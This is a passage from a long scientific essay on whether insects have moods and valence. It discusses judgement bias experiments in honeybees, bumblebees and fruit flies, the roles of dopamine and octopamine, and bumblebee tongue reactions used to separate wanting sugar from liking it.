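Anyone who holds this view has to say that a fly can refuse sugar, run from the place where it is, and be in a good state the whole time. No behavioural experiment can rule that out as a claim about felt valence, but it is hard to accept as a claim about functional valence, because what a creature seeks and avoids is a large part of what that term means.

The simplest error-based account therefore looks wrong as a theory of functional valence, whichever laboratory is right about R58E02. If flies avoid having all their PAM neurons activated, the teaching signal has the wrong sign. If they seek it, they do so even when the Kenyon cells are silent and the signal can't teach them about odours. A teaching signal could still be part of what makes a state good, or an effect of the state's being good. Carruthers's view that an outcome has valence before any learning signal follows fits the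 flies better. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons, which are upstream of PAM, teaches flies to prefer an odour and, at low light intensities, also makes them stay where they are.

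## Do bees have moods?

The flies in the light experiments reacted to dopamine within seconds, but moods last longer. In one version of the error-based account, Eldar and colleagues treat mood as a running average of recent prediction errors. An insect that keeps such an average should expect more after a pleasant surprise and less after an unpleasant one, even from things unrelated to the surprise.

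Bees can't report how they feel, so researchers look for an affect-like state, a lasting internal state that shifts behaviour across situations as a good or bad mood would. The term leaves open whether the animal feels anything. In *Shared feelings?*, Mendl (2026) distinguishes emotions, which are short responses to particular events, from moods, which last longer and usually aren't about any single event. Most experiments test bees within minutes of one event, so they are at least as likely to detect emotions as moods.

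### How a bee treats blue-green

Suppose a bee forages in a box where a blue card marks a feeder with sugar water and a green card marks one with plain water. After enough trips, it flies quickly to the feeder when the card is blue and hesitates when it is green. The experimenter then puts up a blue-green card. The bee has never learned what this colour means, so its speed suggests which outcome it expects.

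One bee's response to the blue-green card is weak evidence of its state, because that bee may simply see the card as more blue than green. The judgement bias test therefore compares two groups of bees. The experimenter first does something pleasant or unpleasant to half of the bees, chosen at random. If those bees then treat blue-green more like blue than the other bees do, researchers call the difference an optimistic bias. If they treat it more like green, the bias is pessimistic.

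The idea comes from research on people, who tend to interpret ambiguous information more negatively when they are anxious or depressed. Harding, Paul and Mendl turned it into a test for rats in 2004, and Mendl counts more than 200 animal studies since then. Meta-analyses broadly support the test, though *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes that some studies have found no bias or a bias in the opposite direction.

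Mendl suggests that such a bias would be useful because an animal that has just had a bad experience is probably in a bad environment, and so should expect less from an unclear cue. In statistical terms, its state works as a prior, an estimate of how likely a good outcome is before the animal looks at the evidence. Suppose a bee normally treats sugar and water as equally likely, and an attack by a predator lowers its estimate for sugar to 30%. A blue-green card that looks equally like blue and green is no evidence either way, so the bee should put the chance of sugar at 50% before the attack and 30% after it. But if a plain blue card is 99 times as likely to appear with sugar as with water, the bee should be 99% sure of sugar before the attack and still 98% sure afterwards. A change of state should therefore show mainly with ambiguous cues, and responses to the trained colours serve as a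 check.

In the most common form of the test, called go/no-go, the bee either goes to the feeder or stays away, and the experimenter records whether it goes or how fast. In an active-choice test, the bee goes to a different place for each colour, so it has to choose one interpretation.

### Shaken honeybees

Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) reported the first such test on an insect in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*. They harnessed honeybees and trained them with two mixtures of the same two odours, in opposite proportions. One mixture came with sugar water and the other with bitter quinine or, for some bees, weaker sugar water. After 12 trials, the team shook 78 bees for a minute, much as a honey badger digging into a hive might, and left 69 alone. Within five minutes, they began testing the bees with both mixtures and three in between.

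The shaken bees were less likely than the other bees to stick out their proboscises for the bad mixture and for the mixture most like it. They responded to the good mixture as much as the others did, so shaking hadn't simply reduced their appetite or dulled their sense of smell.

In a separate set of honeybees, the team measured neuromodulators in the haemolymph, the insect equivalent of blood, about five minutes after shaking. Compared with undisturbed bees, dopamine was lower by about half, octopamine by more than a quarter and serotonin by two thirds. However, levels in the haemolymph may not match what neurons release in the brain. The team also did not test whether restoring the levels would end the pessimism.

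The main doubt about the behaviour is that shaking had its largest effect on responses to the trained bad odour, when the largest effect should have been on responses to the ambiguous ones. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, point out that arousal may have helped the shaken bees tell the odours apart. A bee that discriminates well should refuse the bad odour. Bateson and colleagues reply that the task was hard and the training short, so some bees were still unsure about the bad odour. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out better discrimination. Schlüns and colleagues later found the effect of shaking again, but they used the same kind of test, so the same doubt applies.

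### A drop of sugar on the way to work

In 2016 Cwyn Solvi, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka (cited in some papers as Perry and colleagues) looked for an optimistic bias in bumblebees. They trained 24 bees with coloured cards, as in the blue and green example, but the cards also differed in position. On the way to the test, half the bees found a small drop of 60% sugar solution, twice as strong as the training solution. These bees entered the feeder under the middle card sooner than the others. The groups did not differ significantly with the other four cards.

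The sugar might simply have made the bees livelier. It warmed the thorax, which indicates a higher metabolic rate, but the bees that drank it didn't fly faster and weren't quicker to try feeders whose colours and positions did not lie between the trained ones.

A mood should also carry over to other situations. In another experiment, the team caught each of 35 bees under a sponge for three seconds to imitate a crab spider seizing it on a flower. Bees that had drunk a drop of sugar water shortly before the attack went back to foraging sooner than bees that had not.

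The researchers then repeated the attack on bees treated with drugs, which they put on the bee's body 15 minutes before the sugar. They gave each drug to 20 bees and the solvent alone to another 20. Fluphenazine, which blocks dopamine receptors, made bees slower to resume foraging. Mianserin and yohimbine, which the team used to block octopamine and serotonin, had no significant effect. Fluphenazine might just have made the attack worse for the bees, so the team also gave it to 16 bees that got no sugar. Those bees took about as long to resume foraging as bees given neither the drug nor sugar, which suggests the drug cancelled the benefit of the sugar.

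Fluphenazine also slowed bees at the middle card in the colour test. But every bee in that comparison had drunk sugar, so nobody knows whether the drug alone would have slowed them.

### Mood or appetite?

Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017), in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, think appetite is a simpler explanation. A taste of good sugar makes bees keener to forage, and a keener bee will try a feeder it is unsure about. Thorax temperature rises with the motivation to forage. The 61-centimetre arena was probably too short to reveal a difference in speed between insects that can fly several metres per second. The drug results also puzzle them. In bees, octopamine signals sugar during learning, but mianserin acts mainly on the serotonin system, so the experiment hardly tested octopamine.

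The best evidence in the original data that the bees were not just keener to feed is that they were no quicker to try feeders with new colours and positions. The attack experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows an effect in a second situation, but both experiments measured how soon a bee went for food, and a bigger appetite would make a bee quicker in both. A second experiment that didn't involve food would be a better test.

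Baracchi and Giurfa have since written the 2026 review with Baciadonna, one of the 2016 experimenters. They conclude that insects seem to have core components of emotion, including valence and persistence, but they still list a brief rise in the motivation to forage or explore as a possible explanation of the sugar result.

### Mood or a shifted response curve?

Another explanation comes from the psychology of learning. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, tested bumblebees with six colours, A to F, in order along a green-to-blue scale. In their first experiment, C came with sugar and F with water. Half of the 32 bees then got a drop of strong sugar solution, and every bee was shown a panel of 24 water-filled flowers, four of each colour. The researchers counted each bee's first 20 visits.

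Bees that had drunk the drop made about 1.6 more visits to D, which lies between C and F. This is the usual optimistic bias. They also made about 1.5 fewer visits to B, on the far side of C, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. An ordinary judgement bias test has no colour like B, so it could not detect this second difference.

Strang and Muth explain the pattern by peak shift. Animals trained with a rewarded stimulus and a similar unrewarded one often respond most to a third stimulus, which differs even more from the unrewarded one. One theory is that attraction to C spreads to similar colours, as does aversion to F, and the animal acts on the difference between the two. The following example uses made-up numbers for three of the colours.

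| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Aversion | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Response | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Aversion after a drop of sugar | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Response after a drop of sugar | 8 | 9 | 6 |

At first the bee responds most to B. If the drop of sugar makes aversion spread less widely, the bee's strongest response moves back to C, and its response to D increases a lot.

In the example, the response to B is 8 in both cases, but its share of the total falls from 44% to 35% because responses to the other colours increase. Strang and Muth counted a fixed number of visits, so more visits to D meant fewer to the other colours. The drop in visits to B is therefore not separate evidence that B became less attractive.

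In this example, the drop of sugar makes the bee less wary of colours that resemble the unrewarded one, which is close to what people mean by optimism. The response-curve account may therefore describe the bias while leaving open whether a mood causes it. Strang and Muth accept that an affective state could change the curves.

Their other two experiments are harder to reconcile with optimism. When they trained bees with C alone, so that the bees had no aversion that could spread to other colours, the drop of sugar made no difference. Someone who favours the optimism explanation could reply that these bees had learned only weakly and had never met an unrewarded colour, so no colour was ambiguous between good and bad. In the last experiment, bees were rewarded at D but not at F. They learned well, showed no peak shift, and again behaved the same with or without the drop, even though E lay between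 the two trained colours. Perhaps they distinguished D from F so sharply that E was no longer ambiguous. With 16 bees in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

These results count against the appetite explanation too. The drop did not make bees start sooner in any of the three experiments, and it did not make them visit A and B more.

### Making the bee commit itself

Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias*, changed the task to separate expectation from appetite. They trained 48 bumblebees in front of a screen that turned blue or green. For some of the bees, blue meant 50% sugar in the left chamber and green meant 30% sugar in the right one, with water in the other chamber each time. When the screen turned blue-green, a bee should go left if it expected the stronger sugar and right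 if it expected the weaker. Lack of appetite might keep a bee from choosing at all, but it wouldn't make the bee go right instead of left.

Before each of five tests, the team shook 16 of the bees for a minute, trapped another 16 under a sponge for three seconds, and left 16 alone. Every bee made a choice in every test, and all chose correctly for the two trained colours. For the colours in between, both groups of stressed bees chose the high-reward chamber less often than the undisturbed bees. Neither kind of stress changed how fast a separate set of 36 bees drank.

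The trapped bees also chose *faster* than the undisturbed ones. In a test that measured only speed, they would have looked optimistic. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 2016 result, which rests on speed. (Procenko's experiment has its own weakness, since the person who ran the tests and scored the videos knew which bees were in which group.)

The team then fitted a signal detection model, which separates how clearly an animal perceives a cue from how it decides what to do. Number the colours from C = 1, the high-reward colour, to C = 5, the low-reward colour. The bee gets a noisy impression of C and goes to the high-reward chamber if the impression falls below a boundary B:

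chance of choosing the high-reward chamber = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − C)/σ))

Here σ is the amount of noise. It came out at 0.56 for all the groups, so stress didn't seem to blur the bees' perception of colour. But the boundary moved from 3.38 in undisturbed bees to 2.55 in shaken bees and 2.68 in trapped ones. With these values, the formula gives the following chances.

| Colour on the screen | Undisturbed | Shaken | Trapped |
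|---|---|---|---|
| Near the high-reward colour (C = 2) | 92% | 73% | 77% |
| Midway (C = 3) | 66% | 31% | 36% |
| Near the low-reward colour (C = 4) | 25% | 7% | 9% |

A bee that gets as much sugar as possible sets its boundary by how common each kind of trial is and how much better than water each sugar is:

weight of high against low = (chance of high × value of high) / (chance of low × value of low)

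The undisturbed bees' boundary implies a weight of 3.6. If they treated the two kinds of trial as equally common, which was correct, then 50% sugar was worth 3.6 times as much to them as 30% sugar. The shaken bees' boundary implies a weight of 1/4.6. If they valued the two sugars as the other bees did, their estimate p of the chance of a high-reward trial satisfies

3.6 × p / (1 − p) = 1/4.6

which gives a p of about 6%. If shaking had made the two sugars equally attractive, p would be 18%.

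Procenko and colleagues find such a large change surprising, because the bees had equal numbers of both kinds of trial in training and reminders of both between the tests. The change could be smaller if bees perceive the in-between colours less clearly than the trained ones. The model also gives only the estimate that an ideal decision-maker would need to behave as these bees did. A real bee may use a cruder rule, such as settling for less after an attack.

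The design addresses the appetite objection well, at least for stressed bees. It addresses Strang and Muth's objection less completely, because moving the boundary also shifts the response curve. The model adds a possible reason for the shift, which is that the bees may expect less reward. But peak shift would show in colours outside the range between the two trained ones, and the experiment included none. It also tested the effects of stress, not sugar.

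### Can one bee make another optimistic?

Romero-González and colleagues (2025), in *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees*, tested whether an optimistic bias can pass between bees. They first repeated the sugar experiment with eight flowers of a single colour, which was blue, green or something in between. As in 2016, bees that had drunk a surprise drop landed sooner on flowers of the middle colour. Other bees got no sugar but spent 30 seconds with a companion that had just drunk some. These bees landed as quickly as those that had drunk sugar themselves, and more quickly than bees whose companion had drunk nothing. Each group had 24 bees.

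The effect disappeared when the two bees met in the dark, so smell and touch weren't enough. It persisted when a long transparent partition separated them, but not when the partition was short. The team suggests that the bees need to see each other at close range and that the long partition forced them close together. Without that explanation, Mendl finds the short-partition result hard to reconcile with a visual effect, and suggests measuring how much time the bees spent near each other.

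The study also tested active choices in a T-shaped maze, with 48 bees in each of two groups, and again found an optimistic bias. Mendl describes the groups as bees that had drunk sugar and bees that hadn't. However, the data published with the study label them "social reward" and "social control", so they differed in whether a bee's companion had drunk sugar. If the labels are right, the test is good evidence that a companion's state affects a bee's choices, but the evidence for the original effect of a bee's own treat still comes from speed and from Strang and Muth's counts of visits.

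Mendl thinks the design of the study supports the conclusion that the observer was in a positive affective state, and he considers the judgement bias test in general a promising measure of valence. He also says that the mechanism is unknown and that whether bees consciously experience such states is still debated. Refractor's *Bees ‘infect’ each other with optimism that spreads through the colony* quotes Fei Peng, one of the experimenters, as saying that the team did not measure neurotransmitters, so dopamine's involvement is only a hypothesis.

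Alternatively, the observer may have learned about food rather than caught a mood. A forager that has just found rich food may behave differently, and a bee that notices this could expect more food outside. A similar test on marmosets gives some support to this explanation. In *Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias*, monkeys that watched another monkey in a positive state did not become more optimistic. Bees could plausibly be better than monkeys at noticing signs of food, but it would be odd if moods spread more easily between bees than between monkeys.

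An error-based account struggles to explain contagion if the errors concern only rewards received. The observer expected no sugar and got none, so its error was 0. The temporal difference error that Daswani and Leike use explains contagion better because it also includes changes in expected future rewards. Seeing an excited companion could raise the observer's expectation of food. If so, the effect should depend on whether excited companions have usually signalled food, which an experimenter could vary.

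### Shaken flies

Flies would be the best insects for tracing an affect-like state to particular neurons, but the evidence that they show a judgement bias is weak. In *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila*, Deakin, Mendl and colleagues (2018) taught groups of flies that one odour came with sugar and another with shock. They shook 15 vials of flies for a minute, left 15 undisturbed, and then gave each vial one choice between plain air and an odour. When the odour was an equal blend of the two trained odours, the share of flies that approached it was 19 percentage points lower in the shaken vials.

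Flies approached the blend about as often as the sugar odour, so it probably did not smell halfway between the two, and this result may not be pessimism even though it looks like it. Shaken flies also approached the sugar odour less, by 16 points, which was just short of significance. For the shock odour the difference was 10 points, and the study's interaction test comes out as reported only if shaken flies approached that odour slightly more. Flies that had partly forgotten both lessons would behave like this. Deakin and colleagues argue against memory loss because the shaken flies still liked the sugar odour more than untrained flies did. That rules out complete forgetting, but not partial forgetting.

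Other measures may suit flies better. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026) found that flies generally kept closer to the walls of an open space after unpleasant conditions and farther from them after pleasant ones. Baciadonna and colleagues also review experiments in which flies exposed to prolonged vibration walked less of their own accord, courted less and responded less to sweetness. These flies still moved towards light as usual, so they were able to walk normally. They had less serotonin and dopamine in their brains.

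Sugar helped these flies recover. Octopamine neurons excited PAM neurons, which activated serotonin neurons that reach the mushroom body. The cluster of dopamine neurons through which flies learn attraction thus also helps to end a lasting bad state. This lends some support to the idea that moods are built from teaching signals, but it doesn't show that the PAM neurons signal a prediction error, since the sugar itself could have excited them.

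### Optimism after an injury

The strangest results are from honeybees. Kuszewska, Żmuda and Gajda (2025), in *Age and attitude*, punctured the thorax of some bees with a needle, anaesthetised others with carbon dioxide for half an hour, and infected a third set with *Nosema*, a gut parasite. They trained the bees with odours at least a day later, or about a week later for the infected bees. All three treatments shortened the bees' lives but made them more likely to stick out the proboscis for odours between the trained ones. In the injury and anaesthesia experiment, which had about 130 bees in each group, responses to the trained odours did not differ between groups. "Rebel" workers, which develop without a queen and live longer than other workers, were more pessimistic than normal bees.

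If optimism in this test indicates a good state, an injured or infected bee is better off than a healthy one. Kuszewska and colleagues attribute the bias to the fact that a bee with little time left to live loses less if a gamble goes wrong. They suggest that the shaken bees in earlier experiments showed an immediate emotional response, whereas their own bees showed a longer-term change in strategy.

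That may be right, but if so, a bias alone doesn't show whether a bee's state is good or bad, and researchers need to know what caused it. Kuszewska and colleagues also used a go/no-go test and accept that their results may reflect motivation. Sick and injured bees could have been hungrier. Either way, the result undermines the simplest interpretation of the test, that optimism means positive valence.

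### What would a running average of errors predict?

In the experiments with treats, the sugar was both good and unexpected. So the bias could come from a running average of prediction errors, as Eldar and colleagues propose, or of the rewards themselves.

None of these studies varied how expected the treat was. They varied only whether the bee, or its companion, got one.

An experiment could separate the two theories by giving some bees a drop of sugar on every trip until they fully expected it. The table shows what each theory predicts for a drop worth 1 and a rate of 0.5. Positive numbers mean the bees are more optimistic than bees that never get a drop.

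| Usual treat | Treat before the test | Average of rewards | Average of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drop | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop on every trip | Drop | 1 | 0 |
| Drop on every trip | None | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The published experiments with treats are all versions of the top row, where the theories agree. Testing the bottom row would be most informative. If bees became pessimistic when a routine treat failed to arrive, even though nothing harmful had happened to them, an average of rewards could not explain it.

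Strang and Muth note that bees in the 2016 experiment got the treat again before each test. If the bees came to expect it, their prediction errors would shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 at the learning rate used earlier for the bee, and each treat would add less optimism than the one before. Romero-González and colleagues have published the order in which each of their bees met the in-between colours, so anyone could check whether the bias weakened over the tests. The check would be rough, because with 24 bees in a group, only about eight would have met the middle colour in any given position.

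The theory also makes a prediction about size and duration. Suppose two bees are alike except that one gets a surprise worth 1, and afterwards both have the same *n* experiences. If mood doesn't alter how those experiences seem, the difference between their moods is

rate × (1 − rate)ⁿ

| Rate | Straight after the surprise | After 5 more experiences | After 20 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.016 | almost 0 |
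| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

A single surprise can have a large effect or a lasting one, but not both. Strang and Muth gave their bees one drop of sugar and then counted up to 20 visits to flowers that held only water, and the bias still showed in the total. But the bias might have come entirely from the first few visits, so the total doesn't show how quickly the effect faded. Eldar and colleagues also hold that mood changes how large later rewards seem, which could make the effect last longer.

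Experiments have therefore not tested whether a running average of errors predicts how large the bias in bees is and how long it lasts. Such a test would need to vary the size of the treats, the number of treats and the delay before testing. Most of the experiments instead repeated the treat or the stress before each test, which is a sensible way to get a clear effect but hides how quickly it fades.

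In *Temporal consistency of judgement biases in bumblebees*, Baciadonna and Nityananda (2026) come closest to studying how long a bee's mood might last. They gave undisturbed bees the same active-choice test in three sessions. A bee's speed in one session moderately predicted its speed in the others, but its choices barely predicted its later choices. They conclude that choices probably reflect passing states and that speed is partly a stable trait. The results are consistent with a mood that fades between sessions, but also with choices made mostly by chance.

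The drug results are a further problem for any theory in which moods are built from teaching signals. Octopamine seems to carry the sugar signal when bees learn, but a dopamine blocker removed the effect of the treat. If both findings hold, a bee's optimism is not an average of the signal that teaches it about sugar. Baciadonna and colleagues suggest that the dopamine effect reflects a system for wanting food.

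## Do bees like sugar, or only want it?

Wanting food is the drive to get it, while liking food is evaluating it positively when eating it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated the two in rats by watching their faces. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* traces the method to the early 1970s, when Jacob Steiner described the faces that babies make at different tastes. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted the test for rats by running liquids into the mouth through a tube, so a rat tastes the liquid whether or not it wants any. Sugar makes rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws. Bitter quinine makes them gape, rub their chins and wash their faces. Berridge and his colleagues found that rats that had lost nearly all their forebrain dopamine would starve beside their food, but still reacted to the taste of sugar as normal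 rats do. This suggests that in mammals dopamine matters much more for wanting than for liking.

### Dopamine on a foraging trip

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling*, looked for a wanting system in honeybees. They followed bees that were foraging or performing the waggle dance, which a returning forager uses to show its nestmates where food is. They also measured dopamine and related chemicals in the bees' brains and interfered with the action of these chemicals.

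Dopamine was high while bees searched for food, fell once they had eaten, and rose again when they danced, according to The Scientist. The Conversation reports that dopamine also surged in bees watching a dance, and was higher in them than in feeding bees. The surge had faded in both dancers and watchers by the end of the dance. Extra dopamine made bees more motivated and better at learning scents. Huang and colleagues conclude that honeybees have a dopamine-dependent wanting system, which is briefly activated by appetite and the memory of a good food source.

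If a bee's dopamine level were its pleasure in sugar, the level should peak while the bee drinks. On the simplest error-based account, valence = M, these measurements would make the search better for the bee than the meal. The signed-error version does better. A forager returning to a feeder it knows already expects the sugar, so outcome minus prediction is near zero when it drinks. A bee watching a dance gets good news about food, which is a positive temporal difference error. The dancer is harder to explain, because it already knows about the food and learns nothing new about it by dancing. Huang and colleagues' explanation, that the dancer recalls the food and wants it again, fits better. (A brain's overall dopamine level doesn't show which neurons released the dopamine, so some of them could still be signalling errors.)

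Some bee researchers also connect dopamine with liking. In *An inhibitory signal associated with danger reduces honeybee dopamine levels*, Dong, Gu and colleagues (2023) studied the stop signal, which honeybees use to discourage a nestmate's waggle dance. Bees that received the signal had less dopamine in their heads, and Dong and colleagues infer that the signal can make food less pleasant. Raising brain dopamine made bees feed and dance for longer, but both changes could reflect either liking the food more or wanting more of it. Showing that dopamine affects liking would require a separate measure of liking.

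### What a bee's tongue does after the sugar has gone

In July 2026, Yonghe Zhou and colleagues published a candidate for such a measure in *Bumblebees' orofacial reactions to tastes provide evidence for affective evaluation*. They offered droplets to bumblebees from 18 colonies and filmed their mouthparts in slow motion. Barron (2026), one of the team, describes the reactions in *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives*. A bee drank sugar water with its long tongue, the glossa. After it had finished and the pipette was gone, it kept extending and retracting its glossa. When given dilute salt water, the bee tasted it, backed away, shook its head and wiped its glossa. Quinine had similar effects.

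*¿Los insectos tienen emociones?* (Vazquez, 2026) reports that the tongue movements were much more frequent after strong sugar than after weak sugar. One would expect this if bees like sugar, but also if they have a fixed reaction to it. To tell these apart, the team briefly warmed some bees to 40°C, which dehydrated them. These bees drank the salt water and then made the tongue movements that normally follow sugar. They also drank plain water, which bumblebees in the study otherwise refused, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Ученые обнаружили, как шмели показывают язык после приема сладкой пищи* (2026).

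The dehydrated bees both wanted and liked the salt water, so that test doesn't separate wanting from liking. Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make ‘Yum’ And ‘Eww’ Faces, Study Finds* (2026) describes three tests that do. The researchers made sugar less attractive by adding salt, by offering it to bees that were nearly full, or by offering weak sugar right after strong sugar. The bees almost always drank it, but rarely made the tongue movements or the movements of disgust.

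Finally, the team dabbed chemicals onto the bees' thoraxes, including dopamine, octopamine and anandamide. Anandamide is an endocannabinoid, a chemical that animals make themselves and that, in mammals, acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Asian Scientist notes a recent finding that honeybees make it from their diet, though biologists had long assumed that insects lack it. Dopamine and octopamine made the bumblebees more eager for sugar without increasing their tongue movements afterwards, while anandamide roughly doubled those movements.

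| Test | Drinking | Tongue movements afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sugar | Accepted | More |
| Sugar with salt, sugar when nearly full, or weak sugar after strong | Nearly always accepted | Rare |
| Salt water when dehydrated | Accepted, though normally refused | Present |
| Sugar after dopamine or octopamine | Keener | No increase |
| Sugar after anandamide | No keener, according to Barron | About doubled |

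Sources disagree about the result in the last row. Barron writes that anandamide did not make bees more reactive to sugar. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to ‘Lick Their Lips’ After Sweet Treats* reports that it made them less motivated to drink sugar, whereas NEWSru.co.il reports that it made them more sensitive to it. Barron's account deserves the most weight because he worked on the study. If anandamide did make bees more eager for sugar, liking and wanting would be less independent than the team suggests. Anandamide has had a similar effect in rats. In 2007 Stephen Mahler, Kyle Smith and Berridge injected it into part of the nucleus accumbens, a reward region of the brain. The rats' liking reactions to sugar about doubled, and the rats also ate more.

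The accounts agree that dopamine and octopamine made bees keener without adding tongue movements, and this matters most for theories about teaching signals.

### Can a chemical teach a bee about sugar without making the sugar better?

Octopamine can replace sugar when a honeybee learns about an odour, and extra dopamine improves this learning. If the tongue movements track valence, anandamide makes sugar better for the bee, but more octopamine or dopamine doesn't.

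Suppose a drop of sugar produces a teaching signal (M) of 1, and a dab of octopamine adds 0.5. If valence equals M, the drop now has a valence of 1.5, and the bee should make more tongue movements than before, but it doesn't. This is evidence against equating valence with a release of dopamine or octopamine that reaches many neurons at once. It also fits one laboratory's finding that flies avoid places where light switches on their reward neurons.

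The best reply is that a teaching signal is a burst that arrives just after a cue, while a chemical on the thorax soaks in slowly and probably raises the background level for a long time. If valence is the rise above that background, the sugar drop still has a valence of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the tongue movements should stay the same, as they did. Daswani and Leike made a similar point about adding 10 to every reward an agent gets. On this defence, valence is still a teaching signal, but it is no longer the amount of dopamine or octopamine.

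The defence still has to explain the effect of anandamide. Perhaps it makes the burst larger. If so, treated bees should learn faster that an odour comes with sugar, because the teaching signal is stronger. With the learning rate of 0.5 from the earlier example, a drop worth 2 instead of 1 would raise the prediction to 1 instead of 0.5 on the first trial. Researchers could test this by giving the same bees ordinary odour training and counting their tongue movements.

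Carruthers, who places valence before the prediction error, should expect the same result, because bees should learn better from sugar if a treatment doubles its valence. If anandamide doubled the tongue movements but left learning unchanged, either the movements don't measure valence or valence matters less to learning than both theories imply.

The bees' response to weak sugar after strong sugar bears on the signed-error version. If a bee expected a drop worth 1 and got one worth 0.5, the error was −0.5, and the bee should have disliked the weak sugar. But the bees drank it, and usually showed neither liking nor disgust. The value of sugar to a bee therefore seems to depend on what it has recently had, as Schroeder's theory of pleasure suggests, but a bee doesn't necessarily dislike a drop that is worse than it expected. Alternatively, the strong sugar may have temporarily dulled the bees'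 sense of taste.

### How good a measure is the tongue?

These arguments all depend on the tongue movements being a sign of liking. NEWSru.co.il mentions that a bee might be expecting another drop or searching for one. Some of the tests can't exclude this, since a bee that is nearly full has less reason to search. The dopamine result is better evidence against it, because a bee that wants sugar more should search more, but these bees made no more tongue movements than usual. The bee might also be cleaning a sticky tongue, which would explain why stronger sugar has a larger effect, but dehydrated bees also made the movements after salt water, which isn't sticky.

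The drug results are harder to interpret. A chemical on the thorax can spread through the haemolymph to the brain, the taste organs and the muscles, so anandamide might affect how the bee moves its tongue and not how it evaluates sugar. John McPartland and colleagues reported in 2001 that insects lack the cannabinoid receptors that mammals have, so anandamide must act on something else in bees. Two animals can respond alike to a drug for different reasons, so a similar response doesn't establish Asian Scientist's conclusion that bees have separate chemistry for wanting and liking "just as in mammals". It would help to find what anandamide acts on in the bee's brain, block it there, and see whether bees that haven't been given anandamide make fewer tongue movements after sugar.

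Smithsonian magazine illustrates the worry about reflexes by pointing out that a person whose leg kicks after a tap below the knee doesn't necessarily like being tapped. The dehydration experiment shows that the bee's reaction isn't fixed, but it could still be a reflex, because reflexes can also vary with the state of the body. A person's knee jerks harder, for example, if they clench their teeth. The experiment also shows that the reaction follows what the bee needs, which is good evidence of functional valence but much weaker evidence of felt valence.

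The same problem exists in mammals, where the taste reactivity test has a much longer history. In 1978 Grill and Norgren reported that rats still reacted differently to sugar and quinine after their forebrain was disconnected from the brainstem. Steiner had seen similar reactions in babies born without most of the forebrain. Many scientists think that feeling in mammals depends on the forebrain, and if they are right, the reactions can occur without any feeling. The test still works as a measure of liking in intact rats, because changes in the forebrain alter the reactions. But neither these reactions nor the movements of a bee's tongue are enough on their own to show that an animal feels pleasure.

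Ralph Adolphs, an emotion researcher at the California Institute of Technology, makes a related objection in Lrytas' *Taip, jos irgi turi emocijas* (2026). He calls the study important and accepts that bees evaluate tastes flexibly. But he points out that actors can produce expressions without feeling the emotion, and that people with paralysed faces still have emotions. He would conclude that bees have bee emotions, not mammalian ones.

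His example of paralysed faces also weakens the argument against teaching signals. If feeling can occur without expression, dopamine might have made the sugar more pleasant without the tongue showing it. But anyone who claims it did needs another sign of the extra pleasure, because otherwise no result could count against the theory.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who works on animal sentience, is more enthusiastic. According to Lrytas, he said this was the first time he had seen wanting and liking separated in the behaviour of bees. "We underestimate insects so much," he says in Smithsonian magazine. The magazine also reports that the experimenters claim only that bees assign positive or negative value to an experience. Barron said in an interview that the bee is "experiencing its world", but in his own article he answers "No" when he asks whether the study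 shows conclusively that bees feel emotions like liking. The experiments support the more cautious statement in his article.

### The drug that took away optimism

Dopamine did matter in the 2016 experiments on optimism, where blocking it abolished the effect of a surprise drop of sugar (*Unexpected rewards induce dopamine-dependent positive emotion-like state changes in bumblebees*). If that effect was a good mood, dopamine is involved in at least one good state. But the bees may only have wanted food more, as Baracchi and colleagues suggest, and Zhou and colleagues' results make this more plausible. Dopamine might also help a good mood last without contributing to the pleasure that started it.

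Giving bees anandamide or dopamine before an active-choice judgement bias test could help decide between these explanations. If liking sugar more puts a bee in a better mood, anandamide should make it more optimistic. If only dopamine has this effect, optimism in bees probably depends more on the wanting system than on liking.

Flies would allow a more precise test. Vazquez quotes Barron as saying that the brains of bees and flies are organised in much the same way. If flies make similar movements after drinking, researchers could activate the PAM neurons with light just as a fly finishes a drop of sugar. The dopamine would then come from known neurons at a known moment, which would avoid the main weakness of applying a drug to the thorax. If the flies made more of the movements, that would revive the idea that the signals that teach attraction are good states, at least when they come with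 sugar.

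## How small can a nervous system be and still learn this way?

The experiments so far suggest that valence might depend on four things: a neuromodulator that gates learning, separate channels for good and bad outcomes, a prediction error, and a lasting state like a mood. Bees and adult flies may have all four, so it's hard to tell from them which ones matter. Smaller nervous systems may have only some. If one of the four turns up in a system that nobody believes is in a good or bad state, it can't be enough for valence on its own.

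### Eight dopamine neurons in a larva

A fruit fly larva's nervous system has about 12,000 neurons. Around 120 of them release dopamine, and only eight on each side of the brain release it into the mushroom body. Four of the eight correspond to the adult's PAM neurons and produce learned attraction. The other four, called c1, d1, f1 and g1, correspond to the adult's PPL1 neurons.

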